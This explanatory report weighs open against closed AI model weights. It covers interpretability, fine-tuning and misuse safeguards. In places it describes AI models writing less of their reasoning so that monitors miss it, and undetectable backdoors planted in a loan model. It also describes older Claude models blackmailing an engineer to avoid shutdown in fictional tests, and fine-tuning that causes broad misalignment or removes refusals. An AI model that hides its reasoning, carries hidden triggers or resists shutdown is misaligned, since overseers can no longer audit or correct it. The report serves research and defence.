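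Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, are much more optimistic. Researchers in the field long believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, the basic unit of a network, when they run out of room. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. The neuron was responding to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights.

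The article also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Goodfire has since published more evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

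If Goodfire is right, the weights will become much more informative, and the people who hold them will gain the most. But describing each neuron would not explain a decision. A loan applicant given accurate labels for ten thousand active neurons would know little more about why the bank turned her down. Someone would still have to work out which neurons affected the decision and check by changing them.

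### Written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than activations, and companies often have one AI agent check another's chain of thought for signs of trouble. Someone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole chain of thought, while the provider of a closed model can hide it from customers.

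A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to its decision if the model can reason without writing it down. *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that by December, tests of new models before release had shown that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some were weakening faster than expected.

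AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing out its steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. Ranking patients or deciding on a loan might well take less reasoning than the 40-minute problems, so a model could do all of it without writing any of it down.

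Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that reasoning models had difficulty controlling their chains of thought, even when told they were being monitored. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving out content when instructed to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests show that models can do this, but AISI gives no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

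Written reasoning will probably continue to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps as pre-training makes them better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it writes. The OpenAI researchers also expect monitoring to become harder, though they call these two abilities imperfect measures of how well reasoning can be monitored.

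The decline of written reasoning makes white-box access more valuable. Lindsey gives this decline as a reason to improve and use tools that inspect activations directly. The hospital could try such tools on a model it has downloaded. With a closed model, it would have to rely on the provider to use them and report the results.

### Triggers that inspection can't find

Even an auditor with the weights, the training data and excellent tools can miss something the model's maker deliberately hid. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the decision when the input contains a secret trigger. The model handles ordinary applications normally, so it passes the bank's accuracy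 tests. But the company can tell applicants, for a fee, how to guarantee approval by making a small change to their application, perhaps to the last few digits of the amount they request.

They prove two results, which protect the backdoor against different kinds of auditor. The first applies to any model and uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model reverses its decision when the input carries a valid signature. An auditor who can only submit applications has no practical way to find one on which the altered and original models differ. The proof doesn't cover an auditor who can read the weights.

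The second result does cover that auditor, but only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the training starts from. No efficient program can then tell the altered model from a clean one, even with the weights and all the training data. The guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. These problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and hidden patterns in random data.

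Today's language models are far more complicated than the models in the second proof. A later paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), extends the idea to language models and to networks deliberately made hard to read. It keeps the same standard, under which no efficient program can find the backdoor even with a complete description of the network.

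Some backdoors may still be detectable. A careless attacker may leave plenty of traces, and *AuditBench*'s auditor found many of the behaviours planted in its models. But an inspection that finds nothing can't prove that a model has no backdoor, so the bank still has to consider who trained it.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't require finding the backdoor:

- The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand mathematical proof that the company carried out the training correctly. This works if the bank is only renting computing power. It is much harder if the bank also relies on the company's expertise to decide how to train the model.
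- The bank could train the model a little more and hope to disrupt the backdoor, but the kind based on signatures can survive this.
- The bank could add random noise to each application, such as a few dollars to the requested amount, before the model processes it. This can scramble a trigger if the bank knows roughly how large a change the trigger involves. Too much noise would spoil the ordinary decisions.

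A fully open model allows another defence in principle. Someone else could repeat the training from the published code and data, using their own random numbers. The original developer would have had no chance to tamper with the resulting model in this way, though the computing for a leading model would be very expensive.

### Who gets to look

Closed developers already have white-box access to their own models. OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) compares a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning that made it misbehave. Anthropic's interpretability team helps investigate incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about Google DeepMind's change of direction, Neel Nanda says his thinking was influenced by Anthropic's internal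 study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested. Closed developers can also compare unreleased versions of a model, which someone with only the final weights can't do.

Publishing the weights therefore does more to widen who can examine a model than to improve what they can learn from it. Wider access still matters a lot, because a company that investigates its own product may overlook a fault or decide not to report it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that open weights let regulators, civil society and independent researchers check whether a model behaves as its developer claims. Z.ai, which publishes its own weights, helped write the framework, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Z.ai, since others can examine its models.

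Outsiders also ask questions that a developer might never study. Ai2 reports that researchers at two universities and a cancer centre used both Olmo 3 and a search of its training data to study how models reason about drug names.

A developer could give outsiders much of this access without publishing anything. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies could run probes and alter activations on a closed model, and they could study the strongest models before release. But the company or a regulator would choose the evaluators, and researchers who weren't chosen couldn't repeat their work.

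Public weights may also be of little use to the people affected by a model's decisions. If the bank downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and fine-tunes it on its own loan records, only the bank can study the version that rejected the applicant, since the public has just the original that Moonshot released. She would learn more if a regulator could make the bank rerun her application with one fact changed, and the regulator could require this whether the original model was open or closed.

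## Whether editing a model gives reliable control over its behaviour

If a hospital finds that its triage model underrates chest pain in women, its engineers can try to correct this with further training. They gain control only if the model then rates such cases correctly for new patients and doesn't get worse at something else. Training can produce the intended change, but it can also alter behaviour it wasn't meant to affect, or have little effect on cases that don't closely resemble the training examples.

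### How fine-tuning changes a model

Suppose the engineers collect several thousand records of women with chest pain, with a cardiologist's urgency rating for each. The training software runs the model on a record and checks what probability it gives the cardiologist's rating. It then calculates which way to move each weight to raise that probability, and moves it slightly:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L = −ln p

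Here p is the probability of the correct answer, and L is the loss, a measure of error. ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w changes, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. When training raises that probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51.

This calculation does not protect the model's other behaviour. The weights that help it rate chest pain also help it rate stomach pain and refuse dangerous requests. Engineers can add examples of behaviour they want to preserve, but only if they think of that behaviour in advance.

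Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper. A model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

Training changes only B and A. Suppose W has three rows and three columns, B is a single column containing 1, 2 and 0, and A is a single row containing 0.1, 0 and −0.2. The product BA changes the first row of W by (0.1, 0, −0.2), the second by twice as much and the third not at all. Six numbers specify all nine changes, but the change to each row has to be a multiple of A. Adding columns to B and the same number of rows to A allows more varied changes. The number of columns in B is the rank.

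The reduction is much greater for a large matrix. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has 67,108,864 values. At rank 16, B and A each have 8,192 × 16 values, so LoRA trains 262,144 in total, about 0.39% as many as the full matrix has.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that LoRA needs a fraction of the computing power that ordinary fine-tuning does, but often produces a model that gives worse answers. Thinking Machines, which uses LoRA in its Tinker service, says its version can match ordinary fine-tuning.

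LoRA still requires holding the original model in memory. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 975 billion weights. Just running it takes about 2 terabytes of graphics memory, for example on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, or 600 gigabytes when compressed. A clinic could fine-tune a small model on its own hardware, but it would almost certainly rent hardware to edit one this large.

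LoRA also makes an edit easy to undo. If the engineers store B and A separately from the original weights, removing them restores the original model exactly.

### Teaching a model investors' judgement

The hedge fund Bridgewater used Tinker to train a model to identify documents its investors would want to read. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks, including deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor and finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. Investors could easily make such choices but found it hard to explain them. For example, an article about Donald Trump's threat of new tariffs on China counted as relevant, but one about his claim to Greenland did not.

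| Model and method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude and GPT models, given a plain description of each task | About 50% |
| The same models, given instructions written by experts | Mid-70s |
| The best closed model tested | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after a standard form of reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the final training method | 84.7% |

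Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies OpenAI's GPT 5.5 as the best closed model. The trained Qwen model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than GPT 5.5 and cost about a fourteenth as much to run per task.

Bridgewater's researchers ran the test themselves, using documents they had kept out of the training set, and The Next Web's *Thinking Machines debuts Inkling, a giant open model* (2026) notes that the evaluation wasn't independent. The tasks are about sorting documents, although the article describes them as financial reasoning. The labels reflected the judgement of Bridgewater's own investors, so "accuracy" means agreement with those investors, who could be wrong about the market.

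Even so, the result supports the claim that a model can learn know-how from examples when experts can't state it as rules. The quality of the examples mattered a lot. Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, and models trained on them did poorly. The researchers then had their experts check only the documents where the trained model's labels differed from the original ones.

Bridgewater's published results cover accuracy and cost. They don't show whether the training changed how the model behaves on unrelated requests.

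### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When they asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers praised Nazis, suggested violence as a quick way to make money or advocated wiping out humanity. A copy of GPT-4o that they had trained on secure code didn't do this.

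The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected because the answers were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen before the experiment. The lower rate is probably the better guide to how often the problem occurs.

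In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each dataset caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

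A hospital whose training records contain a few honest mistakes is in less danger than these experiments might suggest, because the bad advice they used was deliberate and came from another AI model. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent after training or was already slightly misaligned before it.

Models also differ in how easily they become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the others, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both of two training runs, and three more did in one. Reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect, and all 12 models trained on it became misaligned. Some of that misalignment was the trained behaviour itself, because the test included questions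 about people's safety. Seven of the 12 also became less truthful, which is better evidence that the effects spread beyond the trained behaviour.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link between model size and the effect among eight open-weight models with up to 70 billion weights. This doesn't necessarily contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, who found a consistent effect only above 200 billion. The two newest models in the later study changed least, so results from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, may overstate the danger in current models.

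In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data, such as the length of the answers. The effect therefore seems to be real but hard to predict, which is still a serious problem for someone who wants an edit to do only one thing.

### Why the effect spreads

A model trained on insecure code could learn to write flawed code, or it could learn to act like a malicious character, who would write flawed code among other things. Wang and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility by comparing GPT-4o's internal features before and after training. A feature they linked to a "toxic persona" became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the problem.

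Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of persona features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents from a public training collection for text connected with the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and people intent on harm. If they are right, a model learns these characters during pre-training, and an owner who later fine-tunes a downloaded copy can activate one that the original developer included unintentionally.

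Keeping the edit small doesn't prevent this. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which LoRA at rank 1 was enough to cause emergent misalignment. For the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, rank 1 means training 16,384 values, or 0.02% of the total.

### Remedies that pass the usual tests

Researchers have tried to prevent the spread while keeping the behaviour they trained for. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removing it when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour in the examples, training is less likely to make that behaviour the model's default. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the same idea at an earlier stage of training.

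Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such remedies can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary recipes and fish recipes that contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a prompt mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

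| Remedy | Reported benefit | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Mix in harmless examples | Under 0.4% misaligned answers from GPT-4o on the usual questions, even with 90% insecure code | 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, if the prompt asked for the answer in a Python format |
| Train on harmless examples afterwards | Wang and colleagues suppressed misalignment with 200 examples | Dubiński and colleagues still found it in code-like prompts after 10,000 |
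| Inoculation prompting | A fall from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini | Instructions similar to the one used in training, or even opposite to it, can bring the behaviour back |
| Inoculation at an earlier stage | A fall from 41% to 17% outside the training subject | The remaining 17% |
| Stop training early | No misalignment in 5 of 7 cases, with at least 90% of the task learned | Never this successful with reckless medical advice |
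| Lower the learning rate | 76.5% less misalignment in GPT-4o, with 97.7% of task performance kept | About a quarter of the misalignment |

Rao and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about quick repairs. In their experiments, the apparently rapid return to good behaviour largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

Prompts that trigger hidden misalignment may be rare in a general chatbot but could be common in a specialised product. A hospital, for example, would probably train its model on patient records in a standard format and then use that format for every new patient. If the training had taught the model a harmful behaviour that appears only in that format, the model would seem fine in ordinary conversation but show the fault when handling the patient records it was trained for.

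### Good behaviour that doesn't spread

Developers have nearly the opposite problem when they try to teach good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a fault in Anthropic's older Claude models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The obvious remedy was to train a model on thousands of similar situations in which the AI behaved well.

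At first, training on about 10,000 such examples reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then had a model write new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, which they removed before training. These answers explained why the AI shouldn't do the harmful thing, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. A larger set, of about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

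The researchers matched that result with only 3 million tokens of very different data. In these conversations, the AI gave thoughtful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma but was never in the dilemma itself. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour, whereas training on imitations of the test hadn't reduced misbehaviour in separate audits. An owner who looked only at the original test would have thought the two edits equally good.

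Another method was to train models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the documents resembled the test.

Anthropic's researchers tested the company's own models and say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. In December 2026, Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has the weights, the training data, full-time specialists and far more computing power than any hospital. If it still has difficulty getting good behaviour to carry over to new contexts, a hospital can't assume that owning the weights will give it reliable control.

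Training on insecure code can change a model's opinions about humanity, while training on thousands of examples of good conduct barely changes how it handles a similar dilemma. This may be because a model learns more from what the examples imply about the assistant's character than from the actions themselves. Unexplained security flaws suggest malice. Declining to blackmail someone reveals little about an AI's character, because it might have overlooked the opportunity, but explaining why blackmail is wrong reveals much more. This would also explain why the original study found no emergent misalignment when users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Dubiński and colleagues later found some in GPT-4.1 after the same training, but only when the test questions contained cues from the training data.

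### Prompts and weights compared

Thinking Machines argues that people must put their values into a model's weights because a prompt leaves the deeper habits unchanged. The Bridgewater project seems to support this. Better instructions improved the closed models' accuracy by about 25 percentage points, but then progress stopped, even with automatic methods for improving the prompts. Training produced a model that did better than any of the closed models.

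However, Bridgewater compared prompting some models with training a different one, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training. The task was also to identify which documents investors find useful, which is closer to skill than to values.

Other experiments count against the claim. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research in which examples of bad medical or security advice in a prompt caused misaligned answers on other subjects 2% to 17% of the time. Insecure code in a prompt had no such effect. A prompt can therefore sometimes change behaviour well beyond its own subject without altering any weights. Training can also have only a shallow effect, as Anthropic found when 10,000 good examples made little difference.

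Prompts and training also work together. The training answers that reduced misbehaviour to 3% came from a model that had received an ethical instruction. The prompt improved the reasoning, and training made that reasoning the default even without the instruction. This helps a hospital that doesn't want its model's priorities to depend on every piece of software sending the right instructions.

Values trained into a model's weights may not be safe from manipulation through prompts. In the insecure-code experiments, asking for an answer in a Python format was enough to make hidden misalignment appear. Gwern hopes that a model trained on one person's values would resist an attacker's instructions, but an attacker who found a similar cue in such a model could use it.

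The evidence so far suggests that training often makes behaviour persist better than prompting does, though the change may still be superficial. This is a weaker claim than Thinking Machines makes. A fairer test, which none of these experiments quite provides, would give the same model the same values by both methods and compare the results in unfamiliar situations and under attack.

### What to measure before and after an edit

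The *Inkling Model Card* tells deployers to run their own tests of performance, safety and fairness for their particular use and population. For the hospital, that means testing the original model as well as the edited one, because otherwise nobody can tell which faults the edit caused. A useful comparison would include:

- **The intended change.** The engineers should check whether the model now rates chest pain correctly in women whose records they didn't use for training, including records from other clinics.
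- **Nearby decisions.** Ratings for men, or for women with other symptoms, could have become worse.
- **Unrelated behaviour.** The engineers should test for deception, discrimination and dangerous advice separately, along with general ability, coherence and willingness to refuse.
- **Prompts that resemble the training data.** They should ask some of the unrelated questions in the format of a patient record, since that could reveal misalignment that ordinary questions miss.
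- **A control model.** They could train a second copy on the same records with the original model's ratings. Changes that appear in both copies probably come from the training process and not from the cardiologist's corrections.
- **Repeated training runs.** An edit that is harmless in one run can cause misalignment in the next, as Schreiber and Goldstein found in three models.

Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, EMERGE, covers several of these points. It uses 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, and excludes items on the same subject as the training data. If r is the share of answers that show a behaviour, the benchmark measures the change as:

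Δ = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

If deceptive answers rise from 60% to 72%, Δ is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30. A rise from 0% to 30% gives the same score, because each is 30% of the largest increase possible from its starting point. The hospital should also look at the raw percentages, since rises of 12 and 30 percentage points could have very different effects on patients.

Measuring each behaviour separately matters because a single score can miss a change. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced an average score of zero on the original eight questions but raised discrimination by an average of 0.18 on the EMERGE scale. A bank or hospital that relied on the older test would have missed this rise in discrimination, which should be a serious concern for either.

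An edit can also have almost no effect. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed after any of the 13 kinds of harmful training, possibly because LoRA reached only part of its unusual architecture. This resistance might protect the model from harmful edits but also make it harder to correct.

### What a fine-tuning API allows

Many of these edits don't require a downloaded model. Bridgewater trained Qwen through Tinker, and Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on poisonous recipes through OpenAI's service. A provider's involvement therefore doesn't prevent harmful side effects either. An API customer can also mix in harmless examples, use inoculation prompts or train on conversations about ethical dilemmas, as Anthropic did. Training on documents about an AI's character would be harder to copy, because Anthropic started with the base model, the version before chat training, and a customer would need a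 provider that offers one.

The customer's other options depend on the service. Schreiber and Goldstein note that OpenAI's API doesn't provide the intermediate versions needed for early stopping, so they lowered GPT-4o's learning rate instead. Tinker gives customers more control over training, and Bridgewater used intermediate versions of its model in its method. Tinker can offer this control even when a model's weights aren't public. Sacra's *Thinking Machines* reports that customers can fine-tune Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, although its weights are initially closed.

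Someone with the weights can also check the model's internals for signs of misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes signalled misalignment before misaligned answers appeared in their tests. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Someone with the weights could use such analyses to choose which questions to test first. A customer of a closed model would need the provider to run the analyses, as OpenAI did in its research on GPT-4o.

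Owning the edit is also less useful without the model it was made for. If a provider let the hospital download B and A but kept W, the hospital could not apply the correction on its own. If the provider then retired the model, the engineers would have to train the correction again on a different one and repeat all their tests.

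## Whether safeguards and oversight of misuse survive the release of weights

The kind of training that corrects a hospital's triage model can also remove a model's safeguards against misuse. Some safeguards are programs that a provider runs around the model, and others are behaviors trained into the weights. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained behaviors and can remove them with further training. Some developers are therefore looking for longer-lasting limits, mainly by keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

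### What a download leaves behind

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai says it protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai wanted these to distinguish attacks from legitimate work, such as fixing bugs or authorised security testing. Of these protections, only the effects of the training are in the weights.

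| Safeguard | On the provider's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider checks whatever passes through | The owner decides whether to run any |
| Identity checks and account bans | The provider can turn a person away | There is no account to close |
| Monitoring over time | The provider can look for patterns across many requests | Only the owner, or a hosting company, can see the requests |
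| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests | The model declines them until someone retrains it |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Users can supply the missing documents | Users can also train the model on them |

The loss of monitoring may matter more than the loss of filters. Suppose somebody asks a model to check whether a hospital's login page has a known flaw. The request could easily come from the hospital's own security staff. If the same account asks about 400 hospitals in one night, its user is probably preparing an attack, but a filter that checks each request separately will not detect the pattern.

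A provider can also improve its safeguards as people find ways around them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists this among the options that a developer permanently loses by releasing a model's weights.

### Why trained refusals don't last

A model that refuses to explain how to attack a water-treatment plant may still have the relevant knowledge in its weights. Refusal training makes the model more likely to decline but doesn't reliably erase what the model learned in pre-training. Further training can make the model less likely to refuse, which makes that knowledge available to anyone who asks.

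Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Many of the people who make or use these versions probably mean no harm, since refusals also hinder novelists and security researchers. But Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. At best, a developer can make removing them too laborious for most people.

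An owner can also weaken refusals by accident. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data led models to produce harmful answers. Some of these experiments used providers' fine-tuning APIs, so customers of closed models can cause the same problem. The provider, however, can test the new version and block it.

Refusals can fail even when nobody has altered the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and tested its safeguards against hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. In a second test, it refused none of 10 tasks that asked it to build exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without stating a malicious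 purpose.

The model's refusals therefore seem to have depended largely on what people said they wanted the exploit for, and attackers can leave out their purpose. Refusing all such work would hinder defenders, who also build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. A provider can give verified defenders more freedom than anonymous customers, but a downloaded model has no comparable way to check who is using it.

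CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI treats these results as a minimum because the tests used only prompts and did not modify the weights.

Closed models can have much firmer safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, simple techniques got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time. The tests also covered Claude, and Fasano and colleagues found that the techniques didn't work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk (2026) points out in *Open weights, no brakes* that two of the three techniques require access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers, so they couldn't be used on Claude at all. The third uses ordinary text, and Claude refused it. That is the only comparison in which both models faced the same attack. The other two show how much a provider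 gains by keeping the weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers can try to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by filtering its pre-training data, which means removing documents on that subject before training starts. If a model never learns how to make a dangerous virus, an attacker can't get that knowledge by removing its refusals. They would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

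In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. A fast check passed most documents, and a slower one examined the rest. To test whether this safeguard could survive the release of weights, they tried to teach the missing knowledge back to the finished models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after pre-training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

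Filtering dangerous information out of the training data is a much more durable safeguard than a refusal, but it limits only what the model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use such information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right documents may therefore get around the filter without changing any weights, so the filter helps most against people who don't know what to look for.

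The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training that followed, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents. (O'Brien helped write both papers, so this isn't an outside assessment.) Their review of other experiments suggests that the subject of the filter matters a great deal:

| What developers try to filter out | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of biological threats | Much less knowledge in several experiments, but one version of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss |
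| A whole field of science or engineering | More durable safeguards |
| A narrow scientific topic | No lasting protection |
| Toxic language, or willingness to answer harmful requests | No lasting protection |
| Hacking | Unclear, because attack and defence rely on much the same knowledge |

Thinking Machines offers a plausible explanation for why filtering worked in biology. Much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, such as which conditions and reagents work, and a model learns these from particular documents instead of working them out. By contrast, a model that has learned ordinary English needs only a few examples to produce insults. But the company accepts that a capable model might be able to work out some of what a filter removed.

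It is hard to say why filtering failed for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it, so precise comparisons are difficult. They also don't know whether larger models, which can learn more from each document, need stricter filters. O'Brien's models were small by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many weights, and at that scale a model might learn more from the few dangerous documents that slip through. The filter would also have to catch dangerous text in every language the model reads.

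Moonshot tried filtering the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the frontier. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking.

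The drop is a little more significant than it looks, because it doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack required ten such tasks in a row with no retries, the chance of completing it would fall from about 37% to 12%. But an attacker who runs a model privately can usually try again, and each attempt takes only computing time.

The result fits the expectation that hacking is hard to separate from programming. Much of the knowledge needed to exploit a memory flaw in a browser is also needed to repair it. Moonshot could presumably filter more aggressively, but at some point the model would become worse at the ordinary software work most customers want it for.

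### Testing the model an attacker could make

A developer that expects people to alter its model can make the alterations first and measure the result. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and gave the biology version access to web browsing. They compared these versions with other models on tests of dangerous abilities.

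Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it wasn't a large advance. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

This is a much harder test than asking the released model harmful questions, because it accounts for attackers with money and skill. The result still depends on how good the testers are. OpenAI knew its own model well and had plenty of computing power, so few attackers in 2025 could have done better. But an attacker a year later might have better training methods, and the weights would still be available. OpenAI also set its own threshold for "High".

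Thinking Machines gave its Inkling models three sets of tests before publishing them:

- **Its own tests.** These covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and other harmful requests, including some in which the model could use tools. One set paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound.
- **Outside testers.** Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage by the model itself.
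- **Versions without refusals.** The company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its tests of weapons knowledge and hacking again.

The versions without refusals gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The outside testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what those models already allowed. Thinking Machines gives no scores for these results, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was.

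OpenAI's test was more demanding because OpenAI trained its model to be better at dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines trained its models only to be willing to do them, so its test wouldn't reveal how much further training could improve their abilities, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

### The risk that one more model adds

Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the Inkling model would probably add no "material risk" to what people could already do, though it didn't claim that the model was harmless. Its conclusion is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing tools, including web search, already allow. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied the idea to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

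Suppose criminals break into the computer systems of 50 clinics a year with existing tools, and a new open-weight model raises this to 60. The marginal risk of the release is the ten extra break-ins, not all 60. If clinics used the same model to fix flaws and prevented 15 break-ins, the total would fall to 45, and the release would have done more good than harm.

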